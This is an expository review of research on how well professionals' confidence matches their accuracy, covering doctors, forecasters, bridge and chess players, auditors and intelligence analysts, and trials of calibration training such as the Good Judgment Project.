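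In an American study of skin disease diagnosis, beginners were the most overconfident. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, showed clinical photographs to 14 medical students, 31 dermatology residents and 24 qualified dermatologists, who chose among three diagnoses for each. The students were overconfident by 14.8 points, the residents by 5.5 and the dermatologists by 6.3. The students were also the least accurate, so the hard–easy effect could explain their greater overconfidence.

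Resolution rose with training here too. When the same person gave a right and a wrong answer with different levels of confidence, they were more confident in the right one about 54% of the time for students, 62% for residents and 68% for dermatologists. The difference between residents and dermatologists could be due to chance. But dermatologists made more use of their confidence than residents did, and were more likely to order a test, ask for advice or start treatment when they were unsure.

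The two studies cover different parts of a career. Helm and colleagues found that overconfidence fell greatly between medical school and residency and hardly changed after that. Cartocci and colleagues tested no medical students and found that confidence rose most after the first year of using the instrument. A doctor could plausibly become less overconfident while learning the basics of a specialty, then gain confidence in its hardest cases without getting better at them.

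### Eardrums, mouths and a knowledge test

In other recent studies, confidence and accuracy have moved more closely together. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors to diagnose ear infections from 21 images. Before they saw any computer suggestions, the results were:

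| | Right diagnoses | Confidence (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 64% | 4.0 |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 61% | 3.7 |
| 6–10 years | 64% | 3.9 |
| 11 years or more | 69% | 4.2 |

Newer doctors were slightly less accurate and slightly less confident than students, while the most experienced doctors were highest on both measures. This gives no sign that confidence grows faster than accuracy over a career, although a six-point scale can't show whether any group was overconfident.

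Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, tested 71 dentists and 181 students on seven cases, each with a photograph, a short history and five possible diagnoses. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and these ratings were a useful but far from reliable guide to accuracy. After adjusting for the case and for differences such as age, the researchers found that each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.265. Someone with a 50% chance of being right at a confidence of 5 would have a 72% chance at 9.

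Only one of the seven patients had cancer, despite the study's title. Participants recognized it 63% of the time, with an average confidence of 6.7. They did worst on a patient with facial palsy. Only 35% diagnosed it correctly, yet average confidence was 6.3. Most saw that half the face was paralysed, but some chose the wrong side. The healthy muscles pull the mouth towards themselves, so the working side can look like the damaged one, and people who misunderstand this have no reason to doubt their answer.

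The dentists were more confident than the students on all seven cases, and participants over 35 were more accurate than younger ones on all seven. Both confidence and accuracy therefore seem to have risen with seniority, but the published results don't show which rose more.

*Periodontal precision* examined how well dentists in Asian countries classify gum disease. The correlation between people's average confidence and their accuracy was 0.37 among specialists, 0.28 among general dentists and 0.16 among students, though the figure for students could be due to chance. These results suggest that specialists judge their own ability better than the other groups do, but the groups were too small to establish that the differences are real.

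Trainees can be underconfident and still tell which of their answers are more likely to be right. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* reports a survey in which 206 anaesthesiology residents got 81% of the items right but said they were confident about only 64%. Their confident answers were right 91% of the time and the others 63%, but about half of the residents were confident in at least one wrong answer. The wording of the question may partly explain their underconfidence. A resident who is 80% sure of every answer, and right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but will look underconfident if they reserve "confident" for near certainty.

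### Written cases and real patients

Most of these studies used descriptions or photographs instead of patients. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, 57% of which relied on written cases. They conclude that clinicians' confidence is not well calibrated, whatever their experience, but only 33 of the studies analysed calibration. Some of these found overconfidence and others underconfidence. Experience did not reliably improve calibration, though experienced clinicians seemed better at recognizing complex cases and lowering their confidence.

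Written cases have the advantage that researchers know the right answer. With real patients they often don't, which is the main reason 20 of the 77 studies didn't measure accuracy. But a doctor reading a case can't examine the patient, ask another question or see whether the symptoms improve. Results can also change with the format. Aiyer and colleagues cite a finding that nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

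The choice of cases could also make experienced clinicians look more overconfident than they are at work. In an invented example, 90% of a doctor's patients have routine problems, which the doctor diagnoses correctly 95% of the time. The other 10% have misleading symptoms, and the doctor diagnoses 40% of them correctly. If the doctor can't tell the two kinds apart, they should be 89.5% confident in every diagnosis, which matches their accuracy across all patients. But if a researcher makes half of the test cases misleading, the doctor will be right only 67.5% of the time and will appear overconfident by 22 percentage points.

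A student who has seen few patients isn't used to being right and may be more cautious on the same test. Some of the difference between students and veterans could therefore come from the mix of cases the researchers chose. Even so, the doctor's failure to recognize misleading cases is a real lack of resolution and can harm patients.

### Comparing juniors with seniors

All of these studies compared people at different career stages at a single point in time, so the groups differed in more than experience. The experienced nurses in the simulation were about nine years older than the students and had trained in an earlier period. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that younger dermatologists may be more comfortable diagnosing from images online, which could hide a benefit of experience. Older clinicians may also have forgotten some of what they learned or missed newer methods. Yang and colleagues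 cite a systematic review in which doctors with more years of practice were more likely to provide lower-quality care.

People also leave these professions. As in the anagram game, those who doubt themselves may be more likely to quit, which would raise the average confidence of those who stay. If the weakest nurses quit, average accuracy will rise too. To separate these effects from the effects of practice, researchers would have to test the same nurses as students and again ten years later, with equally difficult cases, and include those who had left the profession.

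## Professions whose confidence matches their accuracy

Weather forecasters, expert bridge players, auditors and one group of intelligence analysts have given probabilities that came close to matching how often they were right. Comparing them with the political experts, finance chiefs and doctors described earlier may help explain why long experience leaves some people overconfident and not others.

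### Weather forecasters

Forecasters in the United States have published daily probabilities of rain since the 1960s, so anyone can check them. The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler did so in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), and concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities both for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. According to Larrick and Feiler, when the forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. When Tetlock's political experts were equally sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

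The match between confidence and accuracy is more surprising for temperature forecasts, because most people who give ranges make them far too narrow. Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* describes an experiment in which experienced forecasters gave a range for the temperature and the probability that it would fall inside. The naïve sampling model attributes most people's narrow ranges to their reliance on a few remembered cases, but forecasters can consult decades of records for the same place and time of year.

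People in these professions also find out quickly when they are wrong. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. After 20 such forecasts, she will typically have seen six dry days instead of the expected two. A well-calibrated forecaster would see six or more only about once in 90 sets of 20. Someone who makes several of these forecasts a week will have good evidence of the mistake within two months. A political analyst who makes two a year will need ten years to collect as much evidence, and may be working on a different country by then.

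Weather forecasters may be well calibrated partly because they consult computer models as well as their own judgment. Their calibration also depends on past weather being a good guide to future weather. In American forecasts made up to a year or so ahead between 1995 and 1998, the stated probabilities differed substantially from how often the events happened, probably because those years were warmer and wetter than 1961–90, the period forecasters used as their standard for normal weather. Events given higher probabilities still happened more often, so the forecasts had useful resolution despite their poor calibration.

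### Bridge players

In the card game bridge, two pairs of players bid against each other. The winning bid becomes a contract that commits one player, the declarer, to taking a certain number of tricks. Nobody can see all the cards when the bidding ends, so everyone has to estimate the declarer's chances of making the contract.

In 1987, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked bridge players to estimate the probability that a contract would be made. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which experts were clearly better calibrated than less skilled people.

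In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated the task with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw, who made 2,318 forecasts. Their forecasts were much too extreme in both directions. When the players were certain or almost certain that the declarer would succeed, the declarer did so about 75% of the time. When they thought success impossible or very unlikely, it still happened about 40% of the time.

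The amateurs had excellent feedback, because every deal ends within minutes and everybody sees the result. So prompt feedback alone can't explain the experts' calibration. One difficulty is that a result doesn't tell players whether they judged their chances accurately. Krawczyk and Wilamowski point out that players rarely put an explicit figure on their chances. A player who thinks "this should work" and then fails can blame the cards, whereas a weather forecaster who said "90%" has left a record that others can check.

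Carelessness probably doesn't explain the amateurs' errors either. At two of the tournaments, the researchers paid three randomly chosen players 100 złoty each, regardless of their forecasts. At the other two, they paid three players up to 200 złoty depending on their Brier scores. The players who could earn more by being accurate did no better, though the rewards were small and players had little chance of winning them.

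Keren's comparison also can't show that becoming an expert improves calibration. A player who misjudges the chances of making contracts will bid badly and lose, so people with poor calibration may never become experts. Experts' calibration would then reflect selection as well as training. Selection might instead favor poorly calibrated people in a profession that rewards sounding sure, as television does with political pundits.

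### Auditors and intelligence analysts

In 1982, Lawrence Tomassini and colleagues asked auditors for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true figure. The ranges were slightly too narrow, missing the figure 7% of the time instead of 2%. But in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people's ranges of this kind missed 20% to 50% of the time.

Auditors spend their careers comparing what a company's accounts ought to show with what they do show. They also have reason to be cautious, because an auditor who is too sure of a false figure may end up in court. Either could lead them to give wider ranges, and the 1982 result can't show which one does.

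In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that intelligence analysts had made in their ordinary work, writing strategic reports for the Canadian government. The forecasts had very good calibration and resolution. When the analysts erred, they were mostly underconfident, so Mandel and Barnes could improve the forecasts by moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. Senior analysts had better resolution than junior ones.

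The analysts were more underconfident about harder forecasts, although the hard–easy effect would lead us to expect more overconfidence. They were also more underconfident about forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. Perhaps they became more cautious when they knew a mistake would be embarrassing or harmful.

Tetlock's experts did much worse than intelligence analysts on similar subjects, but they had to answer the questions he chose, and he avoided easy ones. Analysts have more say over which predictions go into a report and can leave out questions they consider hopeless. Their record is therefore a good guide to how far readers should trust their reports, but it doesn't show that they would have done better than Tetlock's experts on his questions.

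### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

An influential explanation of why some experts deserve trust came from Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Klein had spent years studying people with impressive intuitive skills, such as the commanders of firefighting crews, and Kahneman had spent years on errors of intuition, including his own as an army interviewer. After comparing their evidence, they agreed that experts develop reliable intuition only when their environment offers valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable connection with what will happen, and they have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues.

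Herbert Simon described intuition as nothing more than recognition. Fire commanders usually consider only one plan, which comes to mind because the situation reminds them of others they have seen or heard about. They then imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can sometimes detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. At first they couldn't explain how, but when researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses identified a set of signs. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

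Experienced fire commanders can learn the warning signs that a burning building often gives before it collapses, but traders have no comparable signs to learn because no public information reliably shows which share will rise. Signs can be useful without making the outcome certain. Bridge and poker players often lose after making the right decision, but good decisions lead to better results over many games.

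In a review published in 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau had already sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Kahneman and Klein summarize his lists:

| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Accountants, astronomers, chess masters, grain inspectors, insurance analysts, livestock judges, mathematicians, photo interpreters, physicists, soil judges, test pilots |
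| Poor | Clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, intelligence analysts, personnel selectors, psychiatrists, stockbrokers |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Auditors, nurses, physicians |

Shanteau thought that the professions in the top row had more predictable outcomes, more practice and better feedback. They also tend to judge things that don't change during an examination, such as a soil sample, whereas most professions in the second row judge people. Larrick and Feiler note that human behaviour is hard to predict because it has many hidden causes.

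These lists measure performance, not calibration, so a livestock judge could grade cattle very well and still be too sure of each grade. They also reflect the evidence available in 1992, and the Canadian analysts' record suggests that intelligence analysts don't belong in the second row for all their work.

A more serious problem is that researchers often can't tell how valid an environment's cues are until they see whether experts succeed. Kahneman and Klein infer from the failures of Tetlock's experts that long-term political events are effectively unpredictable. If researchers always reason this way, no result can count against the theory, because they will conclude that any experts who fail lacked valid cues. When Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts of up to 25 years, specialists were clearly better than others at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. So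 the environment did contain some valid cues, at least for that question.

Meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee skill either. Kahneman and Klein cite baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed but still gave too much weight to a player's appearance and too little to useful information. Statistical analysts later found better cues in records that had already been available to the scouts.

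Kahneman and Klein distrust confidence as a guide to accuracy because an intuition that comes from years of relevant experience feels the same as one that comes from a superficial resemblance. The well-calibrated forecasters and bridge players show that confidence can be an excellent guide in some settings. But a patient or client who doesn't know the expert's record can't easily tell whether they are in one of those settings, so the warning is still sensible.

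### Skill in one part of a job

Kahneman and Klein call an uneven mixture of skills "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of most professions. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Auditors may be good at judging "hard" figures, such as how much customers owe a company, but much worse at recognizing signs of fraud. An experienced fire commander may misjudge a burning skyscraper if damage has stripped the heat protection from its steel frame, because hardly anyone has had a chance to learn how such a building behaves.

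People with fractionated expertise can become overconfident when they carry the confidence earned at one task over to another. In Kahneman's view, therapists, financial professionals and intelligence analysts often get enough feedback to become good at short-term judgments. Feedback on their long-term judgments is late, rare and ambiguous, so they may conclude from their short-term success that they understand the patient, company or country in general.

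Suppose a financial analyst predicts whether companies will meet their sales targets. She is right 80% of the time and, after years of feedback, is 80% confident. Clients then ask her which of those companies' shares will beat the market, and she is right 50% of the time. If she is still 80% confident, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. More years of predicting sales will strengthen her confidence without correcting this error.

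Larrick and Feiler describe a similar divide between valuing a share and predicting how its price will change. Experts can learn to estimate a reasonable price from a company's earnings and what investors pay for similar companies. But once enough experts have done so, the market price already reflects what they know. Sports experts can likewise estimate how many points a football team will win by, but can't reliably say which teams will do better than the published estimate. Professional football teams are good at recognizing talented college players, but no team is consistently better at it than its rivals, because all of them have invested so heavily in it. In each case, people can be experts and still have no basis for confidence about the question whose answer would make them money.

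For the same reason, we shouldn't generalize from the good cases. We can't infer much from the auditors' 98% ranges about how well they would judge the honesty of a client's managers, or from good forecasts of tomorrow's rain about forecasts of next winter.

Klein thinks the experts he has studied are less prone to overconfidence. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to give opinions on matters outside their competence, and they know which colleague to ask instead. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Klein's impression comes from years of fieldwork and has no figures to support it, but it suggests that saying "that isn't my field" is a useful sign that an expert has at least thought about the field's limits.

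### Calibration without skill

The two conditions explain how people become skilled, but calibration may require something different, because people can be well calibrated without skill. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of days.

People can be well calibrated without valid cues, provided that they know how often similar judgments have turned out right and that this rate stays fairly stable. For example, if a share is equally likely to rise or fall each day and the available information has no connection with the next day's price, nobody can become skilled at predicting its direction. But anyone can be perfectly calibrated by saying "50%" every time, which gives an average Brier score of 0.25. A trader who says "70%" and is right half the time scores a worse 0.29, and could correct this by keeping a record of the forecasts,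 without learning anything about shares.

Feedback matters for calibration even in theory. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people whose probabilities are consistent with one another should always expect to be calibrated if they know the outcome of every earlier event when they judge the next one. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent.

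Dorst's urn of double-headed and double-tailed coins shows how feedback between forecasts affects calibration. Someone who forecasts 100 tosses of the same coin in advance is bound to look badly miscalibrated. Someone who sees each result before forecasting the next toss will say "60%" once, then "100%" or "0%" for the other 99, and get all of those right. A weather forecaster learns today's result before making tomorrow's forecast, but a political scientist who makes ten forecasts about the next decade has to make them all before seeing any results. This argument concerns what a consistent person should expect, and real people may ignore the results, as the Warsaw bridge players seem to have done.

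People can also be skilled but poorly calibrated. The students and IT professionals in McKenzie and colleagues' study knew their own subjects well but gave ranges that were far too narrow. The Canadian analysts had excellent resolution but were underconfident, so their skill justified bolder judgments.

Weather forecasters have valid cues, frequent results and explicit probabilities, and are both skilled and calibrated. When a profession lacks one of these, Kahneman and Klein's theory doesn't tell us whether its confidence will match its accuracy. People without skill become overconfident only if something persuades them that they have it, so a stockbroker with no valid cues could still be humble. The theory's two conditions, valid cues and frequent results, are a good guide to whose judgment is worth having, but they predict overconfidence less well.

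### Chess players and their ratings

If good feedback prevents overconfidence, tournament chess players should be among the best-calibrated people in the world. After they play, their chess organization updates a public rating of their strength, usually with a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The rating predicts how players will score against one another, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is:

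1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, the players thought their true strength was 89 points above their rating. Under the Elo formula, that advantage would give them an expected score of about 0.625 per game against an equally rated opponent, when they should expect 0.5. Their overconfidence was therefore equivalent to a gap of about 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

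UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that about 60% of the players thought their rating was too low, four times the share who thought it was too high. The survey was anonymous, so the players had little reason to boast.

A rating can be too low, especially for a child who is improving quickly, so the researchers checked the ratings again a year later. Only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve.

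Even a player who was right about her strength might not have reached her claimed rating within a year. In a common version of the system, a player's rating changes after each game by 20 times the difference between her actual and expected scores. Someone who is 89 points better than her rating will gain about 2.5 points per game at first against equally rated opponents, and less as her rating catches up. On average, she will have closed about half the gap after 24 games and about three-quarters after 50. We should therefore expect many underrated players to fall short, though 11.3% is still low.

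The lopsided answers are more convincing evidence of overconfidence. Ratings only compare players with one another, so adding 89 points to every rating would leave everyone's chances of winning unchanged. Ratings can't be too low for most players unless they are too high for others. The players who answered the surveys might happen to be underrated more often than other players, but Heck and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in every social and demographic group they examined.

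The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top-rated players were calibrated. Critics of the Dunning–Kruger effect attribute patterns like this to luck on a single test. A rating reflects many games, so luck matters less here, but it still has some effect. The players had competed in tournaments for nearly two decades on average, so long experience had not made all of them calibrated. The top players may have become good partly because they saw their weaknesses clearly, or playing well may have taught them what good play requires.

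This also complicates the finding in Sanchez and Dunning's review that people with long experience show little sign of overplacement. Chess ratings rank players against one another, so claiming a higher rating is a form of overplacement. Most studies of experienced people measure standing less precisely, which makes overplacement harder to detect.

### Judging oneself and judging events

Chess masters are in the top row of Shanteau's table because they judge chess positions well, which is a different task from judging their own strength as players. People may be well calibrated about the world and still overrate themselves, even when they get feedback on both.

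Bridge players show a similar error. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, followed competitive players at a local club for two months. They predicted their results before each session and learned them afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with the others and remembered their past results without bias, but they still overestimated how well they would do. The weaker players were the most overconfident, and repeated feedback on their predictions didn't eliminate the error. Simons suggests that people can know how well they usually do and still expect to do better this time.

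In a 2010 study that Simons cites, Luís Santos-Pinto and a colleague asked chess and poker players to predict their final results before a tournament began. The players expected better results than they achieved, and the weaker chess players were more overconfident than the stronger ones. So people can be overconfident in specific forecasts that they will soon be able to check, as well as in vague claims about their ability.

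People who took Grossman and Owens's logic quiz likewise learned less from feedback about themselves than about someone else. But wanting a result can also distort judgments about other people. Simons cites research in which football fans were overconfident about their favourite team week after week, even though they saw every result. The fans couldn't affect the games, so they weren't overrating their own skill.

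The Warsaw bridge tournaments allowed a test of both explanations because the players had different roles. The declarer plays the hand and wants the contract to succeed. The declarer's partner, the dummy, wants the same result but takes no part in the play. The two defenders want the contract to fail. If wishful thinking distorted the forecasts, declarers and dummies should have been more optimistic than defenders. If players overrated their own play, declarers should have been more optimistic than dummies. Krawczyk and Wilamowski found no reliable difference between the roles.

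One suggestion is that a declarer may play down the chances of making a contract to soften the disappointment of failing. The type of question might matter too. A player judging a contract has just seen 13 cards and heard the bidding, and has to consider how those particular cards might be played. A player predicting a whole evening's results has much less to go on and can more easily imagine an evening without mistakes. Similarly, a chess player may treat a lost game as an exception and judge their strength by how they play on good days, while their rating also reflects the bad ones.

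Weather forecasters can't influence the weather and usually have no stake in it. Auditors and intelligence analysts also mostly judge things they don't control. A surgeon who predicts how an operation will go is judging both the patient's condition and her own skill, and she badly wants it to go well. Her experience could make her very well calibrated about how dangerous a tumour is, but less so about how well she will remove it. Researchers could test for this difference directly by asking chess players to predict the results of both their own games and games between strangers with the same ratings.

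## Trials of feedback and training

Telling people when they are wrong should reduce overconfidence if they are overconfident because they rarely find out. But results alone are evidently not always enough, since tournament chess players see every result and still overrate themselves. Researchers have therefore tried giving more detailed feedback, and have also taught people to argue against their own answers or to start from base rates (how often similar things happen).

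A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't always mean better judgment. Someone who averages 80% confidence but is right 65% of the time could close the gap by getting more answers right. They could also close it by lowering their confidence by 15 points on every answer, but this wouldn't improve their resolution, which is how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

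### Eleven rounds of feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session on how their stated probabilities compared with their results. Koriat and colleagues report that the training reduced 12 trainees' overconfidence from 6.3 points to 2.0.

Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and ten more sessions added very little. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. Repetition therefore helped less than the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) suggests. That guide for decision-makers compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit and repetition. The trainees had probably learned a simple correction, such as saying "70%" when they would previously have said "80%". The training helped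 modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others, so it didn't give people a general sense of how much they knew.

For *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), the same researchers retested some of the trainees three months to a year later. They compared the trainees with untrained people and with eight researchers and assistants, including themselves, who had read the literature on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people.

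| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Confidence–accuracy gap | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Rise in confidence per 10-point rise in accuracy | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

The trained group had the lowest calibration error, so the benefit seems to have lasted. They had become less confident, but the last row, which compares easy questions with hard ones, shows that they were no better than the untrained group at recognizing which questions were hard.

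Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group may have been lucky with the test. The group got about 67% right, the same as in its last round of training, so the correction it had learned still suited the questions. The eight researchers were more sensitive to difficulty, but all were underconfident, apparently because they tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

### Lower confidence on every question

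In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts and found that a correction that helps with one task can do harm on another. The course took three to four hours and included six practice tests, each followed by feedback. Trainees learned to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. They also learned to check their confidence with an imaginary bet. For example, someone who claims to be 80% sure chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and winning it on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. Anyone who prefers the wheel should lower their confidence.

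Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities and judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. They were overconfident about their ranges, and the course greatly reduced this. But they were underconfident about the statements beforehand, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy also fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

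Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence. The study had no comparison group, so they can't rule out other reasons for the change. Most analysts took the second test within five days, so the study also can't show whether the effect lasted. The result suggests that employers should find out whether their experts are overconfident before paying for such a course, since Mandel and Barnes found that the errors in Canadian analysts' forecasts were mostly underconfident.

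Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, in *Categorical Confidence*, had already suspected that successful training only suggests to people how to change the confidence ratings they give. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether calibration and resolution can improve separately. Performance feedback reduced people's overconfidence. Teaching them about the subject helped them tell right answers from wrong ones but made them more overconfident. This is unusually direct evidence that instruction in a subject can raise confidence more than accuracy, and it suggests that experts may need both instruction and feedback.

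Lower confidence can also improve accuracy by making people more willing to accept help. In three experiments published in 2005, Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict from five facts whether potential jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could look at the predictions of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they performed worse than the equation. Ordinary feedback on results and calibration didn't reduce their overconfidence in the first two experiments. Enhanced feedback reduced it in the third, and people then relied more on the equation and made better judgments.

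### The Shell geologists

The best-known story of successful training in a profession comes from Royal Dutch Shell. In *Managing Overconfidence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Russo and Schoemaker write that the company grew concerned in the early 1970s about young geologists who were too sure they would find oil or gas, and whose mistakes cost it millions of dollars in dry wells. According to *Managing Overconfidence in Decision Making*, a set of study notes on Knowt, the geologists' training used varied scenarios and immediate feedback.

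The idea is sensible, because old exploration files could give a geologist in days the feedback that would otherwise take years. But there seems to be no published trial comparing trained geologists with untrained ones, so the story is an encouraging anecdote. Shell also changed its methods in other ways. *Comparison of Predrilling Predictions with Post-Drilling Outcomes, Using Shell's Prospect Appraisal System* (Sluijk and Parker, 1984) reports that from 1975 the company assessed where to drill using a statistical model based on worldwide data. If Shell's predictions improved in those years, the model may explain much of the improvement.

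### The Good Judgment Project

The strongest evidence for training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Philip Tetlock helped to lead in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers over three years. The 344 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests, and the agency had chosen them to be difficult.

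The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in an online team, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training encouraged people to consider how often similar events had happened, to average different opinions and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a quiz with feedback.

| | Average confidence | Right forecasts | Confidence–accuracy gap |
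|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by about two points in both settings. Roughly two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. The benefit was about as large at the end of the nine-month forecasting year as at the beginning.

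All the forecasters, trained or not, also saw their Brier scores throughout the year. Regular scoring may have helped the training to last, but it doesn't seem to have improved calibration by itself. Forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, and even the untrained ones were only slightly overconfident from the start. Moore and colleagues can't say why overconfidence was so low. Their forecasters were unusually well educated and motivated, and had less to gain from bold claims than television pundits do. They also had to give a probability for every possible outcome, which may have reminded them of the ways they could be wrong.

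The finding on experience calls for some caution because Moore and colleagues left out the "superforecasters", the top 2% of forecasters whom the organizers moved into a separate group each year. The analysis therefore excluded some of the people who might have learned the most, although such a small group is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement.

The project's forecasters followed their questions for weeks or months, and their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Oskamp's judges, by contrast, became much more confident as they read a life history but hardly more accurate. Some of the forecasters' improvement came from the passage of time, because it is easier to say whether a government will fall by 30 September when it is already 25 September. Still, the result shows that people can gain confidence in a case without becoming more overconfident. Forecasters who rated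 their own expertise on a question more highly were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated.

Training improved the quality of the forecasts as well as their calibration. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better in each of the tournament's four years. Lower scores are better, and in the first year probability training improved the average from 0.42 to 0.38, on the version of the scale where answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

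An even shorter course may help a little. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice studied 153 business students who forecast college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced the students' overconfidence and improved their accuracy. The study was exploratory, however, and relied on statistical matching to make the groups comparable.

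### Starting from base rates

The Good Judgment Project's training combined many pieces of advice, so comparing trained and untrained people can't show which ones worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the principles they had used. Forecasts they explained by comparing the event with similar past events had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked. The principles about political leaders and institutions had no clear connection with accuracy.

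This is suggestive, but people may have used base rates mostly on easy questions. The worst scores, averaging 1.04, came from forecasts that people explained with a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong. Chang and colleagues point out that people usually conduct post-mortems after a bad forecast, so the reviews probably didn't cause the bad scores.

Base rates address a different problem from feedback. People who read many overlapping reports can use a base rate as a starting estimate that doesn't depend on how many reports they have read. They can also use it to rely on a proper record instead of the few cases they happen to remember.

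Chang and colleagues cite American intelligence agencies' confidence before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, three of the 18 countries in the Middle East, or about 17%, had such weapons. To get from 17% to 90% confidence, an analyst would have needed evidence 45 times as likely to appear if Iraq had the weapons as if it didn't. The right starting point is debatable, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, but the calculation would at least have made analysts ask whether their evidence was that strong.

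### Showing residents the right diagnosis

Doctors often don't learn whether a diagnosis was correct, so feedback ought to help them especially. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* with 69 first-year residents in general practice in Rotterdam. Each resident diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence. About half the residents, chosen at random, saw the correct diagnosis after each case.

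For the main comparison, the researchers converted confidence to the same scale as accuracy, from 0 to 1.

| | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, all cases | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, wrong diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, right diagnoses | −0.35 | −0.25 |

The overall gap was smaller with feedback, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In a later, unplanned analysis, Kuhn and colleagues found that feedback had made residents less confident when they were right. It had barely changed their confidence when they were wrong, which is when a doctor most needs doubts. If anything, resolution was worse with feedback. On the original nine-point scale, residents without feedback were about 1.2 points more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones, compared with 0.8 points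 for those with feedback.

An earlier trial by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration, but its cases were easy. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that people in that trial may have noticed they were doing well and settled on one suitable confidence rating for all cases. On hard cases, seeing their mistakes may likewise make people more cautious about all their answers, including the correct ones.

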